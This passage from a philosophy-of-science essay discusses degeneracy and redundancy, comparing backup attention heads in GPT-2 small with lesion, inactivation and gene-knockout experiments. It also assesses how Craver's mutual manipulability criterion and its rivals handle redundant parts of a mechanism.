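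Figdor describes the order of degeneracy within an individual as the smallest number of brain areas that must be damaged before behaviour suffers. This number can be smaller than the number of ways the brain can do the task. If two networks can each do the task but share one area, damage to that area alone causes a deficit, so the order is one. Finding that an area is necessary therefore doesn't rule out degeneracy among the other parts.

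Figdor also distinguishes degenerate systems that are active together from those in which a dominant system operates and another stays latent unless the dominant one fails. Systems 1 and 2 have the same two patterns of activity.

### Does degeneracy show that one mental function has several realisers?

Multiple realisation is the claim that different kinds of physical system can carry out the same mental function. Philosophers have used it since the 1960s against the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that the anti-reductionist position built on this claim is still the mainstream view. But the early arguments relied on imagined aliens and computers, and critics doubted that multiple realisation occurs in actual animals.

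Figdor argues that neuroscientists already have a testable version, degeneracy, of the claim that one mental state can have many brain realisers, and that cases of multiple realisation are special cases of degeneracy. The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that the claim is implausible, because if it were true, facts about the brain would be of little use to psychology, and such facts have been useful. Figdor replies that testing for degeneracy requires facts about the brain, because the hypothesis is about how functions map onto brain structures. The hypothesis does imply, however, that researchers cannot reliably infer the parts of the brain from the parts of a task.

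Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists compare human brains with monkey brains, and took this practice to presuppose that both species realise a function in the same way. Figdor argues that a shared evolutionary origin is a hypothesis researchers test, and that it does not commit them to treating two areas as the same type.

Other philosophers use a stricter test for calling two realisers different. Polger and Shapiro (2017), in *Bird Brains*, require that the two things be of the same kind under one classification and of different kinds under another. The differences must also contribute to their sharing the first classification, and must be distinct from ordinary variation within that kind. The Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017) applies these conditions to watches. A digital and an analogue watch are two realisations, but two analogue watches with minute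 hands of different lengths are not. Two lobster circuits that differ only in the strengths of the same connections arguably resemble the two analogue watches. *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity* similarly argues that neural differences between organisms can be variation within one type.

Scientists rerouted the visual pathways of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets later responded to light as something seen. Polger and Shapiro deny that this is multiple realisation, because the ferrets' vision was worse than normal and therefore not the same kind of vision. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* accepts that verdict but disputes their treatment of a similar case in owl monkeys. Maimon and Hemmo (2020), in *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, argue that the brain's capacity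 to reorganise comes from mechanisms it already had, and so provides no evidence for multiple realisation.

Much of this depends on how finely functions and structures are described. The rewired ferrets have the function if it is defined as seeing, but not if it is defined as seeing as sharply as a normal ferret. Figdor accepts that the choice matters. If reading by meaning and reading by sound are two functions, for example, then having a separate pathway for each is not multiple realisation. The choice of function also matters for necessity tests, because a coarse measure of behaviour can make partial compensation look complete. But these tests do not depend on whether two structures differ enough to count as separate realisers, because a backup that closely resembles the primary can hide the primary's contribution just as well as one that works differently.

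### Redundancy as inefficiency

Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, define the two terms differently. Active inference is a theory on which the brain has a model of what causes its sensations and updates its beliefs about those causes. Sajid and colleagues equate degeneracy with the entropy of the updated beliefs, which is high when many causes would explain the same outcome. Redundancy is how far the beliefs had to move. With $P$ for the prior beliefs about causes $s$ and $Q$ for the updated ones,

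$$\underbrace{\sum_s Q(s)\log_2\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}}_{\text{redundancy}} = \underbrace{-\sum_s Q(s)\log_2 P(s)}_{\text{cost}} \;-\; \underbrace{\left(-\sum_s Q(s)\log_2 Q(s)\right)}_{\text{degeneracy}}.$$

Their example is lifting a cup, which either hand can do. Suppose the prior beliefs give each hand a probability of one half. If an observer knows only that the cup went up, the updated beliefs are still even, so degeneracy is 1 bit and redundancy is 0. If the observer learns that the right hand lifted it, degeneracy is 0 and redundancy is 1 bit. If the prior had given the right hand 90%, redundancy in this second case would be only 0.15 bits.

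On this account, degeneracy is flexibility, which offsets the inefficiency of redundancy. Using both hands to lift the cup would be redundant. For Edelman and Gally, by contrast, a redundant part may preserve a function when an identical part fails. Sajid and colleagues' quantities also belong to a whole system of beliefs and, they say, cannot be assigned to one part of the brain, so these quantities cannot show whether a particular attention head is redundant.

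### Classifying the backup heads

By Edelman and Gally's definitions, the backup heads of GPT-2 small are degenerate with the name movers. Strict redundancy would require identical heads, but each head has its own weights. The backups also differ in which names they copy, and there is thin evidence that some of them move names on other text, which suggests that they have functions besides backup.

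The heads in the model differ only in their weights and their position in the network, so it is debatable whether they count as structurally different. Figdor notes that Edelman and Gally seem to treat a single difference in neural connections as enough. A head's weights play a similar role to neural connections because they determine what the head reads and writes. By Polger and Shapiro's stricter conditions, backup head 9.0 and name mover 9.9 might be no more different than two analogue watches, because they attend and write in much the same way.

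The negative name movers fit neither definition, because they suppress less without performing the name movers' function. Degeneracy can therefore explain only part of the small drop that Wang and colleagues measured.

The distinction affects what a necessity test can find. If two heads were exact duplicates and either were enough, removing one would make no difference on any text. Removing a degenerate head can make no difference on the Mary-and-John sentences but still matter on text where no other head does the same job, so testing on varied text might detect it without removing anything else.

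## When lesioned brains and mutated genes compensate

Strokes and injuries destroy parts of the brain, so neurologists encountered hidden backups long before researchers began ablating attention heads. When a patient loses an ability after damage to one area, this suggests the area was necessary for it. Price and Friston (2002) argue in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* that when a patient keeps the ability, this doesn't show the area was irrelevant. People often have several ways of doing the same task, and the patient may be using one that survived.

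Scanning healthy people does not settle the matter either. If two brain systems can each do a task and both are active, the scan shows their activity but not that either system alone would have been enough. A system that stays inactive until the other fails does not appear in the scan at all.

Price and Friston therefore propose alternating between lesion studies and brain scans. Suppose that healthy people activate areas A, B and C when they read a word aloud, and that some patients with damage to A can still read. The researchers scan those patients while they read. If only B and C are active, those two areas are probably enough for reading. If a new area D is also active, it may be a backup, and the researchers then look for patients who have lost both A and D.

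The procedure is slow because it depends on the damage that patients happen to have. An area that becomes active in scans after a stroke also may not contribute to the recovered speech. In a review of imaging studies of people who had lost language after a stroke, Price (2005) distinguishes reorganisation that sustains recovery from reorganisation that does not, and calls for studies of more patients with smaller lesions.

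Researchers once hoped that lesions would identify the brain areas necessary for each ability, and that imaging would identify the sufficient ones. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes giving up this hope as a "conceptual mourning". *From Action to Cognition* is less pessimistic about lesion studies, arguing that their main achievement was to divide abilities into components, wherever in the brain those components are.

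That defence works best when there is evidence that each of two abilities can be lost without the other. Suppose abilities X and Y both use area A, but only Y has a backup. Damage to A then abolishes X and spares Y, so the two look more separate than they are. This arrangement could not produce a patient who has lost Y and kept X, because losing Y would require damage to both A and the backup, and damage to A abolishes X.

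### Silencing one side of the premotor cortex

In animals, researchers can choose which part of the brain to remove, record from the rest while it is missing, and then put it back. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) used mice that had to locate a pole and prepare a movement in response. While a mouse waits to move, neurons in its premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, fire differently depending on which movement is coming, so recordings show the plan before the mouse acts on it.

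Li and colleagues used light to silence one side of the premotor cortex in mice whose neurons had been genetically modified to respond to light. The silenced side quickly recovered the activity specific to the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover. They concluded that information from the intact hemisphere corrects the disturbed one.

This result alone does not show whether each hemisphere has its own copy of the plan or the two share a single pattern that survives the loss of half. So Li and colleagues cut the corpus callosum and found that each side could maintain the preparatory activity independently. The data they released cover 91 recording sessions in 19 mice, seven of which were used for the callosum experiment.

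*Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up, found that the backup differs between animals. It reports recordings from both hemispheres of 39 mice, which felt a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and licked left or right to indicate where it had been. When one hemisphere was silenced during the wait, the mice chose correctly on 77.3% of trials, compared with 83.9% normally. By the end of the wait, the difference in the neurons' firing rates between the two choices had recovered to an average of 2.24 spikes per second, compared with 2.87 normally.

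These averages combine mice that responded very differently. In many mice, each hemisphere kept the plan while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also abolished the plan in the right, while silencing the right had little effect on the left. These mice had felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send their signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained another group with the pole on the left, the imbalance reversed. So whether one hemisphere can compensate for the other depends partly on what the animal has learned.

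Redundancy may also depend on how much the brain has to do. *Redundant prefrontal hemispheres adapt storage strategy to working memory demands* reports evidence from monkeys and people, and presents a model in which the two hemispheres store the same items or different ones depending on memory demands. If so, the necessity test could miss a hemisphere's contribution on an easy task but detect it on a hard one.

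### When a sudden loss does too much

In the cases so far, removing a working part had too little effect, so the part looked irrelevant. Removal can also have too much effect, as *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy et al., 2015) showed. Temporarily inactivating the motor cortex in rats badly impaired their learned movements, and inactivating a region called Nif (nucleus interface) in songbirds did the same to their courtship songs. Both skills recover by themselves after permanent lesions of the same regions, even though, by the usual reasoning, the temporary inactivations would show that the regions are necessary.

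Otchy and colleagues resolved the discrepancy in the songbirds. Nif sends signals to a downstream area that controls song, and suddenly silencing Nif disturbed that area's activity. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations* describes how the song returns once the downstream area has adjusted its activity.

Suppose a downstream area works only when it receives about 10 units of steady input, regardless of what information that input carries. Region A supplies 6 units, other regions supply 4, and information about the song arrives by a separate route. Silencing A cuts the input to 4 units, so the downstream area stops working and the song is lost, even though A supplied no information about it. If the area then becomes two and a half times as sensitive, the remaining 4 units have the effect of 10 and the song returns.

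A large effect can therefore be real and still mislead. A does make a difference to the song on the first day, but that doesn't show that A was producing the song.

Zero ablation may disturb a transformer in a similar way, by removing a constant that later components rely on. Mean ablation avoids this by keeping the constant. A neuroscientist who silences a brain region has no comparably simple way to keep its average activity and remove only the variation that carries information.

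Permanent lesions allow time for such disturbances to fade, but also for other areas to take over the lost function, so they are not necessarily a better test. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* reports that deficits after loss of the auditory cortex are often worst at first, and that some researchers take recovery from a permanent lesion to show that the area only allowed other areas to work. But we should also expect recovery if the area did produce the behaviour and another has since replaced it. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon 2015), the neuroscientist Karl Deisseroth responds to the findings by saying that the brain works on several timescales and any one manipulation may show only part of what is happening.

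Experiments on eye movements show that both explanations need to be taken seriously. Electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus makes the eyes move. According to *Methods matter*, permanent loss of one area causes only a temporary deficit, but loss of both causes a lasting one. The surviving area can evidently produce eye movements without the other, so recovery after a single lesion is poor evidence that the lost area never produced them.

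### Touch detection without the barrel cortex

Hong, Lacefield and colleagues (2018), in *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex*, compared temporary and permanent removal of the barrel cortex, the part of a mouse's brain that processes touch from the whiskers, within the same task. Mice in the dark used one whisker to detect a pole, and released a lever for water when they felt it. On some trials the pole moved out of reach, and they had to keep holding the lever.

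Using light to silence excitatory neurons in the barrel cortex blocked about 95% of their spikes. The ten mice tested performed worse, though still well above chance. They moved the whisker less vigorously and so touched the pole less firmly, but they also needed a stronger touch to respond. The loss was therefore partly in movement and partly in sensation.

Hong and colleagues removed the barrel cortex altogether in 11 mice to rule out that a few leftover spikes were enough for the task. The mice were impaired a day later but were back at their old level by the second session. Trimming the whisker then reduced them to chance, so they had not switched to another sense. They had not compensated by whisking harder either.

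Several further results bear on what had happened:

- Performance jumped between the first and second sessions, with no sign of gradual relearning within either.
- Eight mice that rested for three days after the operation were still impaired when they first returned to the task, and then recovered. Practice, and not just time, brought the ability back.
- In eight other mice, Hong and colleagues also damaged the dorsolateral striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. These mice did not recover.
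- Mice that lost the barrel cortex before training learned the task as fast as intact mice. Five of 14 lesioned mice never learned it, compared with 6 of 17 unlesioned ones.

Hong and colleagues consider two explanations. The barrel cortex and other structures may be redundant, since the striatum and several other areas also receive whisker signals by routes that bypass the cortex. Alternatively, other structures may have been mainly responsible for the behavior all along, and losing the cortex temporarily disrupts them. They think the incomplete impairment and sudden recovery raise the possibility of the second explanation.

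These observations don't exclude redundancy. A partial backup would also leave a partial impairment, and an existing backup could take over abruptly, as the later heads in GPT-2 small do. The striatal lesions would block recovery whether the striatum had been doing the job all along or had only just taken it over, so they fit both accounts too. The learning experiment shows that a mouse can detect the pole without its barrel cortex, but it doesn't show which route an intact mouse uses.

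A single lesion experiment can't settle whether the barrel cortex matters for touch in general, because the effect of a lesion also depends on the task. *A rapid whisker-based decision underlying skilled locomotion in mice* reports that mice running in the dark still cleared obstacles almost normally after barrel cortex lesions. But in *A tactile discrimination task to study neuronal dynamics in freely-moving mice*, mice that had to judge the width of a gap needed an intact barrel cortex to perform normally.

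### Why a mutant can look normal

Geneticists face the same puzzle on a larger scale. The review *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) reports that only about 20% of yeast's protein-coding genes are essential for growth in the laboratory. There are two main ways to remove a gene's contribution. A knockout alters the DNA so that the gene no longer works. A knockdown leaves the DNA unchanged but reduces the amount of RNA or protein the gene yields, often with a synthetic strand that binds to the gene's messenger RNA (mRNA), the copy from which the cell makes the protein.

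Knockdowns and knockouts of the same gene often have different effects, and surprisingly the knockout, the more drastic intervention, tends to do less. In 2015 Andrea Rossi and colleagues studied *egfl7*, a zebrafish gene active in the lining of blood vessels. Knocking it down caused severe defects in the vessels, but most fish with a mutated *egfl7* gene looked normal.

One possible explanation was that the knockdown reagent was toxic. Rossi and colleagues tested this by injecting it into the mutants, which had no working *egfl7*. If the reagent did its damage by other means, it should have harmed them too, but it caused minor defects or none. The severe defects in ordinary embryos therefore came from losing *egfl7*, and something in the mutants was compensating for that loss. The likely candidates were the Emilins, a group of related proteins whose levels rose in the mutants but not after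 a knockdown.

This control has not been run in every case. El-Brolosy and Stainier list ten genes for which mutants and knockdowns disagree, and give a proposed compensating gene for only two. They cite a similar control for one of the other eight, *Azi1*. Without such a control, some of the remaining disagreements may be due to side effects of the knockdown, in which case the mutant's normal appearance would be the accurate result.

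Cells can detect the loss of a gene in at least two ways. One is through the absence of its protein. Mice without the ribosomal gene *Rpl22* still make proteins normally because a closely related gene, *Rpl22l1*, becomes more active. The RPL22 protein usually inhibits that gene, so the primary suppresses its own backup, as in System 2. Knockdowns trigger this kind of compensation too, because they also reduce the protein. Knocking out or knocking down either *HDAC-1* or *HDAC-2*, for example, raises the level of the other. So even if neither method produces a visible effect, the gene may not be idle.

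In other cases the trigger comes before the protein is made. Cells with a mutated gene for the protein β-actin make more of the related γ-actin, even when researchers restore the β-actin. In 2019 El-Brolosy and colleagues traced this kind of response in zebrafish and mouse cells to the breakdown of faulty mRNA. Many mutations put a premature stop signal in a gene's mRNA, and the cell destroys the defective copies. *Partial sequence identity in a 25-nucleotide long element is sufficient for transcriptional adaptation* summarises the current model, in which the fragments return to the nucleus and change the activity of genes with similar sequences. Deleting the whole gene leaves no faulty mRNA and does not trigger this response. El-Brolosy and colleagues found that mutants that made no mRNA from the gene had more severe defects than mutants that made the mRNA and destroyed it.

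Certain mutations disable the gene *act-5* in the worm *C. elegans* but leave the worm looking normal. In these mutants, the related gene *act-3* becomes active in the intestine, where *act-5* normally works. *Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* attributes the worm's normal appearance to this response, and the effects of disrupting the response supported that explanation.

The compensation can also depend on age. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* found it in human neurons only during early development. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* describes zebrafish in which older mutants compensated and younger ones did not. The same mutation may therefore look harmless or harmful depending on when the researcher examines the animal.

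### Can you change one part and leave the rest alone?

In *Exporting Causal Knowledge in Evolutionary and Developmental Biology* (2008), the philosopher Sandra Mitchell used knockout experiments to question modularity, an assumption behind Woodward's theory of causation, from which Craver took the idea of an ideal intervention. Under this assumption, an experimenter can change one part of a system without changing the causal relations among the other parts. An organism that reorganises after losing a gene seems to violate modularity. The researcher then observes a different system, and comparing it with the original does not isolate what the gene had been doing.

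Interventionists, who defend Woodward's approach, can reply that modularity concerns the rules by which parts respond, not their current state. In System 2, removing the primary switches the backup on but doesn't change the backup's rule. The same is true of *Rpl22*, whose relative becomes more active because the inhibition has gone, as the intact cell's rules would lead us to expect. The experimenter's mistake was to leave the relative out of the causal model.

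The interventionist has a different reply for *egfl7*. A mutation that also produces faulty mRNA is not an ideal intervention on the protein, because the mRNA can raise the activity of other genes whether or not the protein is missing. The remedy is a cleaner intervention, such as deleting the whole gene. This produces more severe defects, which supports the interventionist's view.

Mitchell's objection is strongest when the rules governing a system change. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action in mice*, reviewing work on rodents and primates, notes that after a stroke damages one motor area, other motor areas reorganise extensively. New connections make the surviving parts respond differently to the same input. An interventionist can test the animal before the reorganisation, or add the slow changes to the model as variables. Neither option helps much if the researcher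 doesn't yet know that a reorganisation is under way, and the second risks saving modularity after the fact by adding whatever variables are needed.

The objection does not explain why difference-making tests fail in transformers. Ablating a head leaves the weights of every other head unchanged, so each still computes its output from its input by the same rule. Modularity therefore holds by construction, yet removing three name mover heads from GPT-2 small barely changed its answer. A necessity test can fail even when the experimenter alters only the parts being tested.

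### Seconds, weeks and a single pass

The speed of the compensation affects what researchers can do about it. The cases range from a fraction of a computation to three months.

| What the researchers removed | What came back | When |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers in GPT-2 small | Most of the preference for "Mary" | In the same pass through the network |
| One side of the mouse premotor cortex, silenced with light | Most of the activity planning a movement | Within a 1.7-second wait |
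| Nif in songbirds, by a lesion | Song | Overnight |
| Barrel cortex in mice, by surgery | Touch detection | By the second session of practice |
| Many inhibitory neurons in a songbird's song area | Song | After 30 to 90 days |

The last row comes from *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics after chronic inactivation of inhibitory neurons*. The paper also reports that some activity in the area stayed abnormal after the song returned, so a recovered behaviour does not mean that the original circuit has recovered.

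When compensation is slow, biologists can test a part before anything replaces it. The tumour-suppressing gene *Rb1* helps keep resting cells from dividing. When researchers deleted it in resting mouse cells, the cells began to divide again. Resting cells from mice that had lacked the gene throughout their bodies did not, which El-Brolosy and Stainier attribute at least partly to increased activity of a related protein, p107. But early testing has a drawback, because the off-target disturbances that Otchy and colleagues found are worst then.

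A network with frozen weights has finished compensating by the time its output appears, so experimenters can't observe the output before it compensates. Waiting doesn't let a disturbance fade either, because every run starts from the same weights. If zero ablation removes a constant that later layers rely on, it will do so on every run. But experimenters can measure direct effects in a network, which nobody can do across a whole brain.

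The premotor cortex recovers within a couple of seconds, which is too fast for extensive rewiring, so the other hemisphere must be using existing connections. In that respect it resembles a transformer more than a brain recovering from a stroke. Neural networks can also change slowly if training continues after a component is removed, since training alters the weights. Researchers who retrain a damaged network before testing it must therefore ask, as biologists do, whether the parts now doing the work could do it before the damage or learned to do it afterwards.

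## How the mutual manipulability account handles redundant parts

In many of the lesion and mutation experiments, researchers removed a part and the behaviour survived. Under Craver's mutual manipulability criterion, researchers test whether changing the part changes the behaviour and whether changing the behaviour changes the part. A part whose removal has no effect may still belong to the mechanism if these two effects are merely enough to show that a part belongs, but not if they define belonging.

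### A sufficient condition or a definition

Write $U$ for "changing the part changes the behaviour", $D$ for "changing the behaviour changes the part", and $R$ for "the part is relevant". As Craver and colleagues set it out, the 2007 criterion consists of two one-way rules:

$$(U \text{ and } D) \Rightarrow R, \qquad (\text{not } U \text{ and not } D) \Rightarrow \text{not } R.$$

Neither rule applies if only one of $U$ and $D$ holds. This happens with a kidney if removal is the only test of $U$.

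Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), took the criterion to be a complete definition, on which a part belongs if and only if both $U$ and $D$ hold. Failing either condition would then exclude a part, so the kidney would not belong to the mechanism that regulates the plasma. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, read the criterion the same way.

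Craver and colleagues reply that the 2007 book states the condition with "if" and not "only if", and that it gives counterexamples to the stronger claim. In 2025 Baumgartner and Casini answered that the two rules together imply a necessary condition, since a relevant part must satisfy at least one of $U$ and $D$. They are right, but this falls short of a definition. The necessary condition requires only one effect and the sufficient condition requires both, so redundant parts can meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. Their better argument is that Craver excluded a part after a single failure in the blood-flow case, which only a definition would justify. His practice therefore favours reading the condition as a definition, although his wording favours reading it as only sufficient. Redundancy is a good reason to prefer the wording, because the definition can exclude parts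 that plainly contribute to the phenomenon.

The definition causes fewer problems if stimulating the part also counts as a way to satisfy $U$. When the input to System 1 is off, P, B and Y are all 0. If an experimenter then switches P on by hand, Y comes on, so $U$ holds. $D$ also holds, because switching on the input switches on P. P is therefore relevant on either reading, even though removing it changes nothing. The same is true of P in System 2.

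However, Craver also required the changes to occur under the conditions that the explanation concerns. If those conditions include the input being on, P is already on. We can then only switch it off, which has no effect on Y, so P's status is again undecided. The result depends on whether we may use experiments on an untouched worm to explain what a worm does when touched. Neuroscientists do this when they inject current into a touch neuron and watch whether the worm reverses, and Craver and colleagues count such experiments as evidence.

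### Matched interlevel experiments

The criterion was revised because of Craver's requirement of ideal interventions, not because of redundancy. An ideal intervention may affect the outcome only through the thing it changes. But a behaviour consists of what the parts do, so anything that changes the behaviour already changes some of the parts. Nobody can change the parts only by way of the behaviour, and on this argument no experiment could satisfy $D$.

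Craver and colleagues respond that experimenters do not intervene on the whole behaviour. They start its input, such as a tap on the head, and measure its output, such as the worm's reversal, while the part acts somewhere in between. The revised criterion, matched interlevel experiments, has four conditions:

1. **Inhibition.** If the experimenter starts the input while preventing the part's activity, the output changes or fails to occur.
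2. **Stimulation.** If the experimenter stimulates the part, the output occurs.
3. **Activation.** If the experimenter starts the input and the output occurs, the part is active too.
4. **Matching.** The activity in the inhibition and stimulation experiments is of the same kind as in the activation experiment, and its values overlap.

A part that meets all four conditions belongs to the mechanism. The matching condition excludes cases in which the experiments concern different activities. For example, brushing a worm's head makes one of its touch neurons fire faster. Overstimulation can kill that neuron, but brushing the head never makes it fire fast enough to die.

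Craver and his co-authors take relevance to be causal betweenness, meaning that the input contributes to producing the part's activity, and that activity contributes to producing the output. The experiments are evidence of this relation, but a part can be relevant even if the experiments don't detect it.

### Running the experiments on Systems 1 and 2

The table adds two parts for comparison. C, from the discussion of System 2, mimics B but feeds into nothing. E is a side effect, which is how Craver regarded blood flow in the brain. It comes on with the input but also feeds into nothing. The last column gives the result of applying the 2007 criterion, read as two one-way rules and with stimulation allowed.

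| Part | Inhibition: Y when the input is on and the part is held off | Stimulation: Y when the input is off and the part is switched on | Activation: value of the part when the input is on | Verdict of the 2007 criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result needed to pass | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| P, System 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | relevant |
| B, System 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | relevant |
| P, System 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | relevant |
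| B, System 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | undecided |
| C, System 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | irrelevant |
| E, either system | 1 | 0 | 1 | undecided |

Every part fails the inhibition experiment, so the 2021 criterion does not settle whether any of them is constitutively relevant. P passes the stimulation and activation experiments in both systems with matching values, while the backup in System 2 passes only the stimulation experiment.

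The revised criterion gives a worse result for P. The 2007 criterion required only stimulation or inhibition, while the 2021 criterion requires both, so P goes from relevant to undecided. Baumgartner and Casini argue that one of the two is unnecessary if being "causally between" means lying on a causal path from input to output, because the activation experiment shows that the input affects the part, and either stimulation or inhibition shows that the part affects the output. Without the inhibition requirement, P would pass in both systems.

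That would also count some parts as components when they contribute nothing to the output. Suppose B comes on with the input, but P blocks B's signal before it reaches the output. The experiments would give the same results as in System 1: removing either part leaves Y on, stimulating either part with the input off turns Y on, and both parts are active when the input is on. Yet only P contributes to the output. To tell this case from System 1, the experimenter has to measure something between B and the output.

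Stimulation distinguishes B from C in System 2, which no measurement on the intact, running system could do. Switching off the input also switches off P, so B can affect the output. With the input on, stimulating B would change nothing, because P would already have turned on Y.

Real backups are rarely this complete, and the inhibition condition requires only *some* change in the output. Removing the three name movers of GPT-2 small slightly lowered the model's preference for "Mary", so they meet the condition.

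But the condition specifies neither the size nor the direction of the change. In the smaller Pythia models, removing the heads that promoted the right name slightly raised the model's preference for it, so these heads also meet the condition if it is taken literally. Disturbing almost any component of a network will shift its output a little, so a condition that accepts any change will be too easy to meet in graded systems. It needs a threshold, but a threshold would again exclude some of the parts with good backups.

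### Other evidence for a part that fails

Craver and colleagues accept that their criterion overlooks redundant parts, with the kidneys as their example, and parts that must be present but don't change while the mechanism runs. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle joining the two pedal arms, is a part of the second kind. Pedalling can't move the bicycle if the bracket is removed, so the bracket passes the inhibition test. But nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and pedalling doesn't alter it.

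For such components they allow other evidence:

- correlations, which can narrow down the possible mechanisms
- the order in which events happen
- facts about space and structure, for example that two neurons do not connect

They add that we may sometimes simply see that one thing causes another.

These kinds of evidence differ in how much they help with redundancy. Correlation cannot distinguish P from the side effect E, since both come on with the input. Timing may not distinguish them either, if E comes on before the output. Structural evidence can, because P connects to the output and E does not. It cannot by itself distinguish P from B in System 2, which is dormant but also connects to the output, but a recording would show that B was off.

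Researchers can use structural evidence in *C. elegans* because they have mapped all its neurons and connections. In a transformer, they can also measure an attention head's direct effect, which is how they found the name mover heads. The evidence is much less complete for larger brains.

Whether structure and recordings are enough also depends on what it means for a part to "contribute to producing" an output. Craver and colleagues leave this open and say that an adequate account must cover mechanisms that work by inhibition and disconnection, as many of the cases here do. N in System 3 takes part in the process but lowers the output, and P in System 2 produces the output and keeps B off. It seems natural to count N as part of the mechanism, but only a worked-out account of production could settle whether it is.

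Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, objects that the 2021 account fits only simple chains, because in most mechanisms several activities run in parallel and are often redundant. When something touches *C. elegans* harshly, for instance, several kinds of sensory neuron respond at once. The objection is a fair one to the experiments but less fair to causal betweenness, since Craver and colleagues say explicitly that the process between input and output may branch, rejoin and contain redundancies. Two parallel neurons can therefore both lie between the touch and the worm's reversal.

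Kistler finds a similar fault in a rival criterion that Baumgartner, Casini and Beate Krickel proposed in 2020. The criterion requires an intervention that changes the part and the whole behaviour together, while directly causing at most one change at each lower level. Parallel activities violate that limit. Even in a single touch neuron, for example, many ion channels of the same type change shape at once.

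### Does the criterion separate members from non-members?

Craver's book set out to distinguish good explanations in neuroscience from bad ones, where a good explanation describes "all and only" the relevant components. Baumgartner and Casini object that the 2021 criterion cannot do this. Failing any of the four conditions doesn't show that a part is irrelevant, so no experiment could show that an explanation includes a part it should leave out. They find this especially awkward in debates about whether devices outside the body can belong to a person's cognitive processes, because the criterion could support including a device but never excluding it.

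This gap exists with or without redundancy, but it leads to more mistakes when there is redundancy. Suppose that a system has 100 parts, of which 20 do the work, and that none of the 20 has a backup or is passive like the bracket. The 20 pass, and a researcher who informally excludes the other 80 makes no mistakes, even though the criterion does not justify this. If 5 of the 20 instead have complete backups, 85 parts fail, and excluding them all throws out 5 that do the work. Failure is good evidence that a part does not belong when there is no redundancy, but redundancy weakens that evidence by an amount that depends on how many complete backups there are, which the researcher usually does not know.

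The criterion still does not use all the information in the results, since P and E both fail but differ on stimulation. One obvious repair would be to bring back the 2007 rule for irrelevance, under which a part that fails all three experiments does not belong. In the table this would correctly exclude only C. But it would wrongly exclude a part that is both redundant and passive. If a bicycle had two brackets, either of which could hold the spindle alone, each would fail inhibition because the other would still hold the spindle, and would fail stimulation and activation because brackets do nothing that anyone could stimulate or record.

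Baumgartner and Casini would accept this result, since they deny that a bracket is a constituent. They argue that counting such standing conditions as constituents would also make gravity and road friction constituents, unless we require constituents to be parts of the bicycle. The 2007 criterion included this requirement, but the 2021 version does not.

They also argue that a part can pass all four conditions without carrying any influence from input to output. In their example, one route runs through a part V and the other through a part W, which always copies the input. The system's behavior depends on background conditions.

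| Background | V is on | The output is on | Experiment that V passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | when V and W are both on | inhibition |
| 2 | only if stimulated | when V is on | stimulation |
| 3 | when the input is on | when W is on | activation |

V passes each of the three experiments in a different background, but the input does not affect the output through V in any of these backgrounds. Requiring all three experiments to take place in the same background would remove this particular counterexample.

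Baumgartner and Casini prefer a different test, in which the experimenter switches the input while holding W at the value it would otherwise have had, and looks for a change in the output. V fails this test in all three backgrounds. They say the test easily handles the kidneys, and it does identify P: in System 1, with B held at 0, switching on the input turns on P and then Y. But the dormant backup in System 2 also passes, because with P held at 0, switching on the input turns on B, and B turns on Y. So the test identifies the working part but also admits one that was not working.

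### Defining membership by sets of parts

Another approach considers sets of parts instead of testing each part separately. On Baumgartner and Casini's own theory, No De-Coupling, a part belongs to the mechanism if it is in a set of the behaviour's parts that meets two conditions. First, every cause of the behaviour must also change at least one part in the set, however many further causes researchers consider. Second, removing any part from the set must break the first condition.

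The requirement is only that a change in the behaviour comes with a change in some part. A part may change while the behaviour stays the same, so removing a kidney without effect does not show that it isn't a component. They write that both kidneys are components because each is in some minimal set, though possibly not the same one.

Systems 1 and 2 show how the sets work, if we treat Y as the behaviour itself. If we count only events that stop the output while the input is on, each such event in System 1 must switch off both P and B, so P alone and B alone each form a minimal set. If we also count an experimenter switching on a single part with the input off, each part can change the output without the other, so the only minimal set contains both. In both cases, P and B each belong to a minimal set.

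In System 2, whether B belongs in the set depends on which events we count. Stopping the output means switching off P and keeping B off. B does not change, so it isn't needed in the set. If artificial stimulation counts, B can start the output by itself and has to be included. The same choice decided whether P was relevant under the 2007 criterion.

In practice, researchers can only support a claim of this kind by repeatedly trying to separate the part from the behaviour. Şerban and Holm apply the theory to long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons after intense stimulation, which many neuroscientists have thought underlies memory. The drug AP5 blocks LTP, and in early experiments it also kept rats from learning their way around a water maze. Later, rats that had already trained in a water maze in another room learned a new maze even though the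 drug had blocked LTP. Some mutant mice in which researchers could not induce LTP also learned the maze.

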